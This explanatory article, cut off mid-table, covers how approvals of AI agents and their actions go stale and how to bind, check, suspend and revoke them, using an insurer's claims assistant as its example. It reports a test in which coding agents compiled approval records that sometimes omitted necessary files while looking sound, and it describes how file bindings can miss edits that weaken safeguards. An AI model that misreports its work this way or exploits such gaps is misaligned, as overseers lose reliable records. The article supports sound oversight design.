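# When an AI system's approval should end: changes, expiry, suspension and the limits of rollback

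## What is approved, and how an approval goes out of date

An approval of an AI system, or of something the system proposes to do, is a judgement that someone makes at one time and others rely on later. For example, a company allows its staff to use a chatbot for a stated purpose, or a manager agrees to a single payment that a program has prepared. The chatbot, the purpose or the payment may change in the minutes or years before someone relies on the approval. Rules for ending approvals set when people must stop relying on them.

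Approval rules once applied mostly to whole products. They now also apply to single actions, because companies connect language models to tools that send messages, alter databases and move money. A model with such tools is called an AI agent. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found that 15 ask a person to approve individual operations while the agent works.

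### Three kinds of approval

A system approval is permission from a regulator, or from the organisation itself, to use an AI system for a stated purpose. US government agencies have long issued similar approvals for computer systems in general. Under *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, a senior official accepts the risk of running a system and signs a decision. When it is issued, the decision sets out terms and conditions, a termination date or how often it will be reviewed, and any events that should trigger a new review. The official can rescind it if the operator breaks the terms, for instance by letting the monitoring lapse.

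A decision approval is consent, by a person or a rule, to one particular output or action. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agent software, gives a strict definition, in which an approval binds one exact effect to one exact state of the world. Under this definition, consent to a goal, such as "fix the grades", doesn't approve any particular action. In the slides' example, a teacher releases a make-up quiz. The request names the course, the student and the opening time, and includes a digest of the questions, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits them. The approval expires after 15 minutes and can be used only once.

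A standing approval is consent given once that covers later actions of the same kind, so the system doesn't have to ask again. The "always allow" button in many agent products creates one. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) offers a clearer example. A shopper can review and approve a finished checkout, or can approve limits in advance, such as a budget and a list of permitted payment instruments, and let the agent complete a purchase within them. Either way, the payment company receives an authorisation for one specific amount, but in the second case no person has seen that amount.

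This is a reason to record which kind of consent an action relies on. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a design, not yet fully built, in which every signed request carries two separate flags. One indicates that the agent is acting within its mandate, and the other that a human has approved this specific action. A standing approval can still be enough to authorize an action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) accepts an "Allow Always" rule if its issuer can derive permission for each exact action from a recorded scope, and if that scope covers everything the action contains. Permission to pay a certain repair shop would not meet these conditions if it didn't mention amounts or account numbers.

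### An insurer's assistant

The example used throughout is an insurer that runs an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads a claim file (the claimant's form, photographs and repair estimates) and drafts a decision letter with an amount. A claims officer checks the draft against the file. If the officer approves it, the assistant sends a payment request to an adapter, the software that turns the request into a call to the bank's payment service.

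The insurer uses all three kinds of approval. Its risk committee granted system approval for motor claims. Officers give decision approvals, alone for amounts below $5,000 and with a senior colleague for $5,000 or more. The head of claims has given a standing approval for the assistant to refund towing fees under $100 without asking anyone.

Seven kinds of change can then upset one or more of these approvals:

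- Source revision: the repair shop sends a new estimate, and the file now supports a different amount.
- Output text: a colleague rewords a paragraph of the letter after the officer has approved it.
- Model or prompt version: the supplier replaces the model, or the insurer rewrites the assistant's instructions, and the same file may now yield a different draft.
- Adapter: engineers update the payment software, which now sends instant transfers where it used to send a batch overnight.
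- Policy: the insurer lowers the amount that an officer may approve alone from $5,000 to $3,000.
- Risk tier: the insurer's risk team moves automated claims work into a higher class of possible harm, with stricter conditions for approval.
- Elapsed time: an approved payment sits in a queue for three weeks while nothing else happens.

A change can end one approval without affecting others. Suppose an officer has approved a payment of $4,800 and the new estimate is $7,200. The officer's approval no longer fits the claim. The committee's approval of the assistant still stands, because everyone expected claim files to grow. The head of claims' rule on towing fees is also unaffected.

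Replacing the model has the opposite effect. It may well end the system approval, depending on how large the change is (the law has its own test, "substantial modification"). But a letter that an officer has already read word for word is unaffected, because its accuracy does not depend on which model is now installed. The insurer might have to stop using the assistant but still be entitled to post the letter by hand, and a single database field reading "approved" cannot record both facts.

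A system approval can go out of date even if the system doesn't change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent that passed its evaluation under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption then makes those assumptions false. The test results are still genuine, but they don't apply to the new conditions, so they no longer justify letting the agent trade alone. The insurer would be in the same position after a hailstorm that brought in thousands of claims unlike any in its tests.

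### The gap between check and use

Programmers call the underlying fault "time of check to time of use". A program tests a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts on the old result. The gap between the check and the action may last a fraction of a second in a file system, but it can last for days when the check is a person's approval.

In an example from *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026), a claims agent approves $4,800 under a $5,000 limit, and then the repair shop sends a better estimate of $7,200. The approval was correct, and no one attacked the system or was careless. Bhadane and colleagues therefore separate the approval, a recorded decision that remains a historical fact, from the permission to proceed, which ends as soon as a fact behind the decision changes. In their design, if the shop later withdraws the new estimate and the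 amount drops back to $4,800, the permission does not revive and someone has to decide again.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often ordinary events make a correct approval wrong. It used five simulated systems, among them a sensor network and a job dispatcher, in which software proposes adjustments and a guard approves them. Shraga and colleagues kept each approved action fixed and applied the same test to it again eight simulator steps later. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals that had been correct now failed. A simulator step has no fixed length in hours, so these percentages can't be used to predict how often insurance approvals would go out of date. When each approval lasted only as long as its distance from the limit and the recent pace of change suggested, the share of outdated approvals fell to between 0% and 1.8%. By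 that reasoning, an approval at $4,800 under a $5,000 limit is much more likely to go out of date than one at $900.

They also count time from when the system observes the facts, not from when the approver answers. If the assistant read the file at 9 a.m., the officer approved the payment at 2 p.m. and it went out at 6 p.m., the payment was based on information nine hours old. Waiting for approval can make the information much older. Agents run inside a "harness", the software that connects the model to its tools and puts questions to the user. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that four of the five harnesses tested wait for an answer with no time limit.

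A user's limits can change during the gap, as well as the facts of the case. Shajari cites a warning from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, about a purchasing agent that obtains authorisation and then uses it to make the purchase after the user's spending limit has fallen. The approval itself can also be withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro gives the case of an agent that prepares a software release whose owner then withdraws consent. The release and its destination have not changed, so a test that looks only for changes to the approved object passes, and the service carries out the release. An insurer that only compared the letter with its digest would make the same mistake if the officer had withdrawn approval after a call from the fraud team. The remedy in each of these examples is a check at dispatch, which tests immediately before the action whether the approval still exists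 and still fits.

A payment can go wrong under an apparently good approval even when the approval is not out of date. Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 security advisories, all for flaws since fixed, from three agent products in use. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but it had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something changed. Advisories cover only problems that people found and reported, so the ratio is a poor guide to how often each kind occurs in everyday use. The cases do show that checking for changes is of limited use when the approval was vague to begin with.

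An approval may also cover a command but miss some of its effects on the world or on stored data. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The database marks the invoice as paid and reports success, but an automatic rule attached to the table also creates a notification that no one approved.

### Stopping and undoing

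Five terms describe what an organisation can do about an approval that has gone out of date, or about actions taken under it. They differ in whether they apply to future actions or to those already taken.

| Term | Future actions | Past actions |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The approval ends at a set time without anyone acting; later actions need a new one | No effect |
| Suspension | Actions stop for a time, and the approval may then resume | No effect |
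| Revocation | The approval or credential ends for good; later actions need a new one | No effect |
| Rollback | No effect, unless the earlier version behaves differently | Software or data return to an earlier state |
| Compensation | No effect | A new action, such as a refund or a correction, offsets one that nobody can undo |

Product certification standards distinguish suspension from revocation in much the same way. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines suspension as a temporary restriction on all or part of what a certificate covers, and withdrawal as revocation of the certificate. The insurer could therefore suspend payments while letting the drafting of letters continue. The first example under both definitions is a product that no longer meets the requirements, so the trigger alone does not determine which of the two to use.

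Some work is pending when a stop arrives. An officer may have an approval request open on the screen, or an approved payment may be waiting in the queue. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* includes a rule that a stop withdraws the open request and the harness refuses any later answer. Without this rule, an officer who clicked "approve" after lunch could set off a payment that the insurer had suspended at noon. The queued payment needs the check at dispatch.

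If $4,800 went to the claimant at eleven, neither the suspension at noon nor a return to last month's adapter will bring it back. The insurer can ask for repayment, but that is a new action that needs its own approval and may fail. Rollback works when the changes can still be cancelled. In the invoice example, Zhang and colleagues' software holds the database changes open for inspection, finds the extra notification and cancels both changes before either becomes permanent. The insurer cannot hold a transfer open this way once the bank has accepted it.

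Bhadane and colleagues' program lists rollback alongside refusal as a possible response to a proposed action. Their paper separates the two, because rollback undoes an effect that has already happened and so is not a stronger form of refusal. Compensation can still be needed after a good check at dispatch. In one of their test cases, the facts changed after a valid dispatch but before the external effect was complete, and compensation was the only option left.

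### Two opposite errors

A rule for ending approvals can go wrong by letting people rely on a stale approval, or by making them approve again when nothing that matters has changed. Reducing one error usually makes the other more likely.

Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases under two controllers, one that judged each proposal once and one that reconsidered after relevant changes. Of 23 actions that should not have gone ahead given the final facts, 15 took effect under the first controller and one under the second. Reconsidering also required more human attention, with referrals to a person rising from 5 to 14 out of 43 proposed actions. The second controller needlessly held one of the 15 cases that had nothing wrong with them, after the amount changed but stayed within the same approval limit. The researchers wrote the cases and rules themselves and chose a comparison controller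 that could not reconsider, so the counts illustrate the trade-off but do not measure it for any real insurer.

A rule for ending approvals has to define which changes are relevant. In a further test, the same researchers placed 10 to 20 irrelevant events after each of five pending approvals. A rule that treated every change to the case as relevant ended all five unnecessarily, while a rule that considered only changes to the facts behind the decision ended none. But the narrower rule requires someone to list every fact that mattered. If a fact is left out and later changes, the stale approval stands and nobody learns of it.

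Asking too often also makes people approve things carelessly. Wang and colleagues note that a single programming task can produce dozens of approval prompts, and they compare these to browser security warnings, more than 90% of which users clicked through without reading. People who tire of the prompts press "always allow". Each press turns a decision approval into a standing one and widens what the agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found no principled mechanism in these products for narrowing it again. A policy of asking every time can therefore produce more stale approvals than it catches. A claims officer who has re-approved a dozen payments because a clerk corrected a phone number will probably only glance at the thirteenth, even if the change is a new bank account.

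## Recording exactly what was approved

A program can treat a new bank account differently from a corrected phone number only if it has a record of what the approval depended on. The record must be complete enough to use without consulting the officer, who may be unavailable when the payment leaves the queue.

### Making the record

The record starts with a list of everything the decision depended on, which Bhadane and colleagues call the decision read set. Each entry identifies a fact or rule, the value observed and its version. For the $4,800 payment, the list would include the repair estimate, the $5,000 limit, the date that limit took effect and the officer's authority to approve motor claims. UT Austin's slides add preconditions, which are facts that must still hold when the action runs. For the make-up quiz, these are that no student has attempted it and nobody has published it. For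 the insurer, one precondition would be that nobody has already paid the claim.

If the assistant relied on documents, the record should identify their contents as well as their names. The format in *Actions with Receipts* (2026) lists supporting passages in the order the software selected them. It identifies each document's content by a digest and also keeps the exact quotation, so that a program can compare the digest and a person can read the quotation.

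Next, the data needs a standard form. One program may write the amount as 4800 and another as 4800.00, which would produce different digests for the same amount. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines a standard form for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. It sorts the field names, removes the spaces between elements and writes every number in one fixed way, but keeps list items in their original order. Very long numbers should be stored as text, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds them, and two 20-digit account numbers that differ only in the last digit could end up with the same digest.

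Standardising a request can also erase a difference that matters. *CATP* (Zhou, 2026) tested software that records the permissions given to two coding agents. For one agent, the software joined the parts of a command with spaces before computing the digest. An instruction to delete one file named "old claims" therefore had the same digest as an instruction to delete two files named "old" and "claims". No later check can recover the difference, so the digest should cover the request as the receiving tool will interpret it.

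A hash function such as SHA-256 then turns the standard form into a digest of 64 characters. Zhou's design puts a fixed label in front of the data, with one label for actions and another for policies, so that nobody can pass off the digest of one as the digest of the other:

digest = SHA-256(label + data in standard form)

*When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) gives a simple method for a group of files: compute a digest for each file, list the file names and digests in sorted order, and compute a digest of that list. A change to any file changes the final digest. The final digest doesn't show which file changed, so the individual digests are worth keeping too.

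An amount can change and then change back, so a matching digest doesn't prove that nothing happened in between. Bhadane and colleagues therefore use the digest only to identify a decision. Their program checks the recorded inputs and the log of later events to find out whether the decision is still current.

The record also needs the approver's identity, the policy version, an expiry time and a one-use identifier. Zhou's software records the policy in force when the decision is made and never reconstructs it later from a policy file that someone may have edited. It saves this record before it allows the action. *Cognitive Admission Control* (2026) requires an approval to expire no later than the first piece of supporting evidence to go out of date. If the insurer treats a fraud screening as good for 12 hours and ran it at 9 a.m., an approval given at 2 p.m. must end by 9 p.m.

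Many designs add a digital signature, which shows who issued a record and makes later tampering detectable. But it doesn't show whether the record is accurate. Zhou made validly signed records that contradicted the log entries they cited, and the checking software accepted them until Zhou added five missing comparisons.

### One-use identifiers

A one-use identifier is a long random number that the software marks as used when it acts on the approval. Without one, the software could pay the claimant twice on a valid approval for $4,800, because every other field in the record would still match the second time. This can happen without fraud if the bank's reply gets lost and the payment software assumes that the request failed and sends it again.

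In the design by Zhang and colleagues, the software marks the identifier as used before it sends anything. It does this in a single indivisible step, so that only one of two competing copies of the program can succeed. If the program then crashes, the identifier stays used. The insurer may have used up an approval without making a payment, and someone has to ask the bank what happened. Marking the identifier after the payment would avoid this problem, but a crash between the two steps would leave the approval usable, and the claimant might get $9,600. For payments, it is usually better to risk wasting an approval.

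The head of claims gave a standing approval for towing refunds, which cannot be limited to one use because it is meant to cover many refunds. The software can instead create an identifier for each refund and separately check that the refund falls within the approval.

### A full record for the insurer

The record for the $4,800 payment could look like this, with shortened digests:

| Field | Recorded value | Test at dispatch |
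|---|---|---|
| Record format | Version 3 | The software supports this version |
| Kind of consent | Decision approval by a person | This action requires that kind |
| Action | Pay $4,800.00 on claim M-20418 to R. Alvarez, account 7719-0042-3391 | The request to the bank is identical |
| Decision letter | Digest 7c1e…a90b | The outgoing letter has the same digest |
| Claim form | Accident date, vehicle and damage described | The values are the same |
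| Photographs | Six files, each with its digest | The same six files are in the claim file |
| Repair estimate | Version 1, digest 19d4…03fe, read at 09:00 | No later version exists, and the digest matches |
| Preconditions | Claim unpaid; no fraud hold; fraud screening passed at 09:00 | The claim is still unpaid, with no fraud hold |
| Policy | Claims authority policy, version 12: one officer may approve amounts below $5,000 | Version 12 is still in force |
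| System approval | SA-7, motor claims | In force and not suspended |
| Payment adapter | Version 4.2, digest b86a…51c7 | The installed adapter has the same digest |
| Model and prompt | Supplier's version name, date of use, digest of the prompt | None; kept for later investigation |
| Approver | Officer 118 | Still has authority and has not withdrawn the approval |
| Times | Approved at 14:00, expires at 21:00, 2 December | The current time is earlier than the expiry |
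| One-use identifier | Random number 5f0a…e2c6 | Unused; the software marks it as used after all other tests pass |
| Digest of the record | e41b…77d2 | A fresh computation over the fields above gives the same result |

The record contains only selected values from the claim form, so a clerk can correct the claimant's phone number without ending the approval. If the record used a digest of the whole form, that correction would change the digest and end the approval. A new bank account changes the approved action, so the payment stops. There is no check for changes to the model or prompt because the officer has already read the letter itself.

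When the payment reaches the front of the queue at 6 p.m., the software runs these tests and, if they pass, sends the request. Bhadane and colleagues require the final check and the sending to be a single step, so that no new estimate can arrive between them. If a test fails, UT Austin's slides recommend stopping, reporting the reason and the current state, and preparing a new proposal without carrying it out. The software never treats an approver's absence as consent.

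European payment law binds approval much more narrowly. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of an EU regulation, the code generated when a payer authenticates a payment is specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates it. According to the European Banking Authority, the regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee, and an account number is one option. An account number is better than a name alone, because a fraudster could keep the claimant's name and substitute another account. But the code would still be valid after a new repair estimate, because it covers the payment and not the reasons for it.

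### Four ways to bind an approval to files

The insurer's risk committee has a harder problem than the claims officer, because a system approval depends on software. Suppose the committee reviews the file that starts the assistant. That file loads the prompt, the adapter's settings and a table of payment limits from other files, so an engineer can change any of these without changing the file the committee reviewed.

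Hossen compares four bindings for this situation. The files are in a repository, which stores a project's files and their history. A "run" is one execution of the approved task.

| Binding | What the record contains | Sound | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file | The file's name and digest | Only if the run reads no other file | Only if the run reads no other file |
| File set | A list of files and one digest over all of them | If the list includes every file the run reads | If the list also includes nothing else |
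| Manifest | The digest of a separate file that lists other files and their digests | If the manifest includes every file the run reads | If the manifest also includes nothing else |
| Whole snapshot | An identifier for the state of the entire repository | Always, for files in the repository | Only if the run reads every file |

A binding is sound if it covers everything in the repository that the run reads. Binding the approval to the start file alone is unsound, because someone could raise the limit in the payment table from $5,000 to $50,000 and the start file's digest would still match. A binding is exact if it is sound and covers nothing else. A snapshot of the whole repository is sound but usually inexact. If a colleague fixes a spelling mistake in a staff handbook stored in the same repository, the committee has to approve the assistant again.

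Some tools load every file in a folder, so an approval that lists only the files present today would miss any added later. Hossen proposes binding the approval to the folder itself, including the names of its contents, and recommends binding it to the whole snapshot wherever a run can use exactly the version that someone approved. A whole snapshot doesn't suit a standing approval that must survive unrelated changes.

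People can review a manifest like any other file, but its digest doesn't show whether the list is complete. SLSA, a specification for recording how software was built, has a field for the items a build used and their digests, and describes the field's completeness as best effort. In *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills*, Zhu and Wang (2026) examined 549 public "skills", packages of instructions and files that extend what an agent can do. Of the 526 that came with extra files, only 21 named all of them in their main instructions. None had a field declaring its dependencies, which the format doesn't require. Anyone who approves such a package will probably have to compile the list from scratch.

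Programmers already choose between broad and narrow bindings. GitLab's *Merge request approval settings* let a team decide what happens to approvals when someone adds to a proposed code change. The team can keep them all, remove them all, or remove only those from the people responsible for the files that changed. GitLab also computes a fingerprint of the proposed change, which helps it keep approvals when a programmer moves the same change onto a newer version of the project. This saves reviewers some work, but the fingerprint doesn't cover the surrounding code, which may have changed.

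### How often the approved file stays the same

Hossen measured how often a one-file binding would miss a change. The first step was to search GitHub, a large public host of code, for files that someone might present for approval and that refer to other files. Checking 30 candidates by hand left 20 repositories, each with a list of the files that determine the outcome of the run. The lists had 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5. Hossen then went through up to 500 commits (recorded changes) in each repository, 5,251 in total.

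Of these commits, 542 changed at least one file on the list. In 296 of them (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so a check on that file alone would not have detected the change. These were ordinary edits by developers. Hossen also showed, in local copies of public repositories, that an edit outside the approved file could weaken a safeguard without failing a check on that file.

The 54.6% figure is rough. Its 95% interval runs from 35.6% to 70.6%, and three repositories supplied 203 of the 296 commits. Without the repository that supplied the most, the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen also chose repositories in which the approved file relies on others, so the result doesn't apply to approvals in general. The study counted every change to a file's contents, whether or not it affected the run. Still, the missed changes occurred in 15 of the 20 repositories, which is enough to rule out binding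 an approval to one file for any task known to read several.

Binding the whole set would have required new approval for all 542 commits, about one in ten, compared with 246 for binding the approved file alone. The share varied widely with the type of task. It was 20 of 1,034 commits for automated decisions based on policy files, and 131 of 277 for reusable steps in automated workflows. An organisation would do well to run this count on its own history before choosing a binding, because approvers may tolerate requests on one commit in fifty but start approving without reading when it is one in two.

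Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, measured a similar trade-off with simulated edits to five public repositories. Their software records claims about parts of a program, such as "the tests pass", and decides which to recheck after an edit. When four randomly chosen parts changed, binding each claim to the whole repository meant rechecking every claim. Binding each claim only to the part it described missed between 23% and 68% of the necessary rechecks. Binding it to that part and everything the part depends on meant rechecking between 7.9% and 81.9% of the claims, depending on the repository.

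The range reflects how programmers had arranged the code. The project at the low end had many separate examples that few other parts relied on. The insurer could likewise reduce repeat approvals by keeping the assistant's files apart from software that changes every week. However, the dependency binding is only as reliable as the list of dependencies, and Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that their program can miss some, such as those that arise only when the code runs.

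### Who should compile the list

It may be convenient to have an AI agent write the record, since it has read the files and often writes the description that the user approves. In June 2026, Hossen tested two coding agents in this role, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each received copies of four projects and instructions for computing a digest over a set of files, but had to decide which files belonged in the set. Each agent did each task eight times. Hossen excluded two runs in which an agent had read a reference answer, which left 62 records.

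The digests were correct in 61 of the 62 records, but the choice of files was much less consistent. For one deployment task, 16 runs from the same starting point produced five different sets of files, and Claude Code produced four of those sets. Two of Claude Code's records left out all 42 configuration files that determined what the deployment would create. Across all tasks, 59 of the 62 records covered every necessary file, but many of these also included unnecessary ones.

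A rate of 59 in 62 still leaves some faulty records, and these look just like sound ones because each has a correct digest, but over the wrong files. Asking the agents to flag difficult cases didn't help either. When Hossen gave them a form with room for only one file and let them declare it insufficient, they did so in 44 of 48 runs where the task needed several files, but also in 15 of 16 where one file was enough. The tests used GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set to none and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models might choose better, but the checker still couldn't confirm their choice from the record alone.

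Hossen concludes that the approval software should compute the digest itself and take the list from a source it can verify. Some deployment tools save the configuration they are about to use, which can provide that source. Otherwise, the project's owners can maintain a reviewed manifest, or the software can bind whole folders, though this will cause some unnecessary approval requests. The software can then treat an agent's list as a proposal and check it against one of these. The insurer's claims system can likewise log which documents it gave the assistant instead of relying on the assistant's account of what it read.

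### What a digest cannot cover

Computing a digest requires access to the data, but when a model runs on a supplier's computers, the insurer can only send and receive text and has no access to the weights. The supplier may offer a fixed version name, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that customers have no practical way to verify that the model behind the name stays the same. The conditions in which the model runs can also differ. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), even honest providers choose their own default instructions and randomness settings, usually without documenting them.

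The record should therefore contain the version name, the date and time of use, the settings the insurer requested, and the results of a fixed set of tests. The insurer could run the assistant on 50 closed claims before the committee approves it, store the drafts and scores, and run the same claims again later to compare the results. The comparison has to allow for some variation, because a model can give different answers to the same request.

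Cheaper tests can run more often. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or word fragments. These fluctuate slightly, so a statistical test compares their averages over repeated requests. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices they used. They monitored 189 hosted models for more than four months and found likely changes at several providers, including nine across 14 models at one company. The method works only where the provider reveals these probabilities. Of the services they could reach through one large gateway, 23% did. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so a positive result is a reason to repeat the 50 claims before deciding whether the approval should end.

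*AgentProv* (2026) uses a test closer to an agent's work. It compares the tools a model chooses in set situations with the choices of a trusted copy, and it detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of model versions tested. The test requires that trusted copy, which a customer may not have.

Live data can change after approval. A digest of a fraud-screening result from 9 a.m. proves what the result was then, but the claimant may have been added to a watch list since. The record should contain the result, its source and the time it was read, and the software should repeat the check at dispatch if the result could have changed.

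Zhu and Wang note that an outside service can change while its web address stays the same. If a service offers no verifiable identifier for the version now running, their design records its address and published description, and classes this as weak evidence. The organisation's policy can then prohibit relying on weak evidence for certain actions. The insurer might accept such evidence for the service that looks up towing rates, where an error costs less than $100, but not for the one that confirms who owns a bank account.

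## Deciding which changes need a new approval

An approval record allows the insurer's software to detect changes, but the insurer has to decide beforehand how to respond to each kind.

### Four responses

People who run an approved system can respond to a change in four ways:

- Carry on and log: the old approval stays in force, and the software records the change so that staff can look into it later. This suits a corrected phone number.
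- Notify: the work continues, but the people who rely on the approval learn of the change, before or after it happens. The insurer's engineers might tell the risk committee that they have moved the assistant's logs to another data centre.
- Test, then carry on: the approval survives if the changed system passes a test that the approver agreed to beforehand. The engineers might run the assistant on 50 old estimates after a repair shop adopts a new form.
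- Stop and ask again: the approval ends, and nothing more happens under it until someone with the right authority has decided again. A new bank account on an approved payment calls for this.

Notification protects people only if they have time to object and know enough to do so. A test finds only the kinds of fault its designers thought of. Asking for approval again can catch faults that the test misses, but it takes up an approver's time and delays the claimant. One change can affect several approvals differently, so the insurer has to choose a response for each approval.

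Regulators have had to make similar choices about products already in use, and an organisation can borrow from their rules even where no law requires it.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes certain uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, as high-risk. Before a high-risk system goes on sale or into use, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment. This shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight.

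A later change can make that assessment insufficient. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act as EU legislators amended it in July 2026. Under Article 3(23), a change is a "substantial modification" if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it has either of two effects:

- it affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, or
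- it alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the modified system stays with its current customer. For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. "Stop and ask again" can therefore mean that a company reassesses its own system, which is a weaker safeguard than the phrase suggests.

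The same article exempts some planned changes to systems that continue to learn after release. Such a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. A hiring tool that adjusts its rankings in response to recruiters' feedback could qualify. Most assistants built on language models stay fixed until someone replaces the model, so the exemption as worded doesn't cover them. Their providers may be able to rely on the definition in Article 3(23) instead, because it excludes any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. It is unclear how detailed the planning has to be, so a provider who wrote only "we will update the model from time to time" would be taking a risk.

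*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European regulation think tank CERRE, applies the definition of substantial modification to the example of a retailer that buys a tool to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion, gives it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are probably a substantial modification, in which case the retailer would legally become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

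CERRE finds other versions of the case harder. HR staff might retrain the tool each year on the latest applications, which could shift its accuracy for some groups. The supplier might replace the underlying model. Or HR staff might lower the cut-off for the shortlist on a settings page the supplier provides. This can change the risk to applicants even though the code and training data stay the same.

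The European Commission has promised guidelines on where to draw the line. CERRE proposes that they sort changes into four layers. With examples from the insurer's assistant added, these are:

- The model: the supplier trains it further on past claim letters.
- The surrounding system: engineers connect the assistant to a fraud database or rewrite its instructions so that it can do something new.
- The safeguards: engineers relax a filter that holds back letters containing medical details.
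- Organisation and accountability: one officer now checks payments that two officers used to check, or responsibility for monitoring moves from the supplier to the insurer.

The layers show where to look for changes. For example, an approval record that lists only software versions would miss a change in who checks the drafts. A change at any layer may or may not be substantial.

CERRE also recommends that the definition of substantial modification normally exclude routine updates. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series in which the paper appeared, and companies that update their products constantly would benefit from a narrow definition. But CERRE also suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification, which would add to those companies' work. An insurer that judges each change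 alone needs a similar check, since twenty harmless edits to a prompt can produce an assistant that the committee never considered.

None of these duties applies yet. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The list includes pricing for life and health insurance but not motor claims, so the insurer in the example would adopt the test by choice.

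Providers have had little official help in preparing. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 deal only with whether a system is high-risk. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming.

### Examples from the Cyber Resilience Act

The closest official examples come from guidance on another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected devices and for software that users install. Its definition of substantial modification has the same two parts. The Commission published the guidance on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but it includes 67 worked examples and use cases.

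Star (2026), a consultancy, describes two examples. In the first, a manufacturer adds a "remember me" option to a login page. The feature is small, but it keeps the user logged in by storing a token on their device, and a thief could steal the token. The original risk assessment had not considered this, so the change is a substantial modification. In the second, a manufacturer patches a flaw in how the software checks its input. The patch takes significant work, but it adds no new purpose or exposure, so it is not a substantial modification.

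The size of a change is therefore a poor guide. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) makes the same point about version numbers and the amount of code changed, and recommends a short review before every release. The reviewers list the interfaces, data flows, privileges and dependencies that changed, then ask what new abuse the changes make possible and whether the existing risk assessment is still accurate. Most releases will pass, and the review leaves a written record of why each one did.

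Security updates usually fall outside the definition because they reduce risk. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the final guidance makes an exception for updates that bring new or increased risks the original assessment didn't foresee, for example by opening a new external interface or sending data along a different route.

Whether adding a feature counts as a substantial modification can depend on whether the manufacturer planned for it. The European Commission's March 2026 draft of the guidance describes two examples. In the first, a dashboard that only displays data from factory machines is updated so that it can also adjust and restart them, which is a substantial modification. In the second, a product is sold with automatic controls built in but switched off, and its manufacturer has already assessed the risks of switching them on and given operators a way to override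 them. An update that later enables these controls is not a substantial modification. The insurer could follow the second example by having its committee assess automatic payments at the outset, even if the assistant will only draft letters for the first year.

The law treats a substantially modified product as new, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that manufacturers need not repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects the change doesn't affect. An internal rule should allow the same. If engineers alter only the payment adapter, the committee can review payments again and keep its earlier findings about the letters. Because these reviews take less work, a strict threshold for new approval is also easier to accept.

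### Plans agreed in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the "test, then carry on" response furthest. For some changes to a medical device, the manufacturer must make a new marketing submission and wait for the agency's decision. This process works poorly for software that its makers improve every few months. A manufacturer can therefore submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a further submission for each one.

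According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance for devices that use AI, a plan should have three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact.

Jha explains in *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is only for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. Minor changes don't need a plan. Under the guidance, planned changes should also keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer can plan to retrain a program that detects strokes but can't use the plan to turn it into one that detects tumours.

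Jha adds that changes outside the authorised plan still need FDA review. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, mention a flowchart in the guidance that helps manufacturers work out their regulatory route. A planned change that fails its agreed test should also count as outside the plan, because the agency accepted the change and the test together.

The insurer's committee could approve a similar plan for estimates that arrive on unfamiliar forms:

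| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | The assistant reads estimates on forms from new repair shops, in English, for cars and vans |
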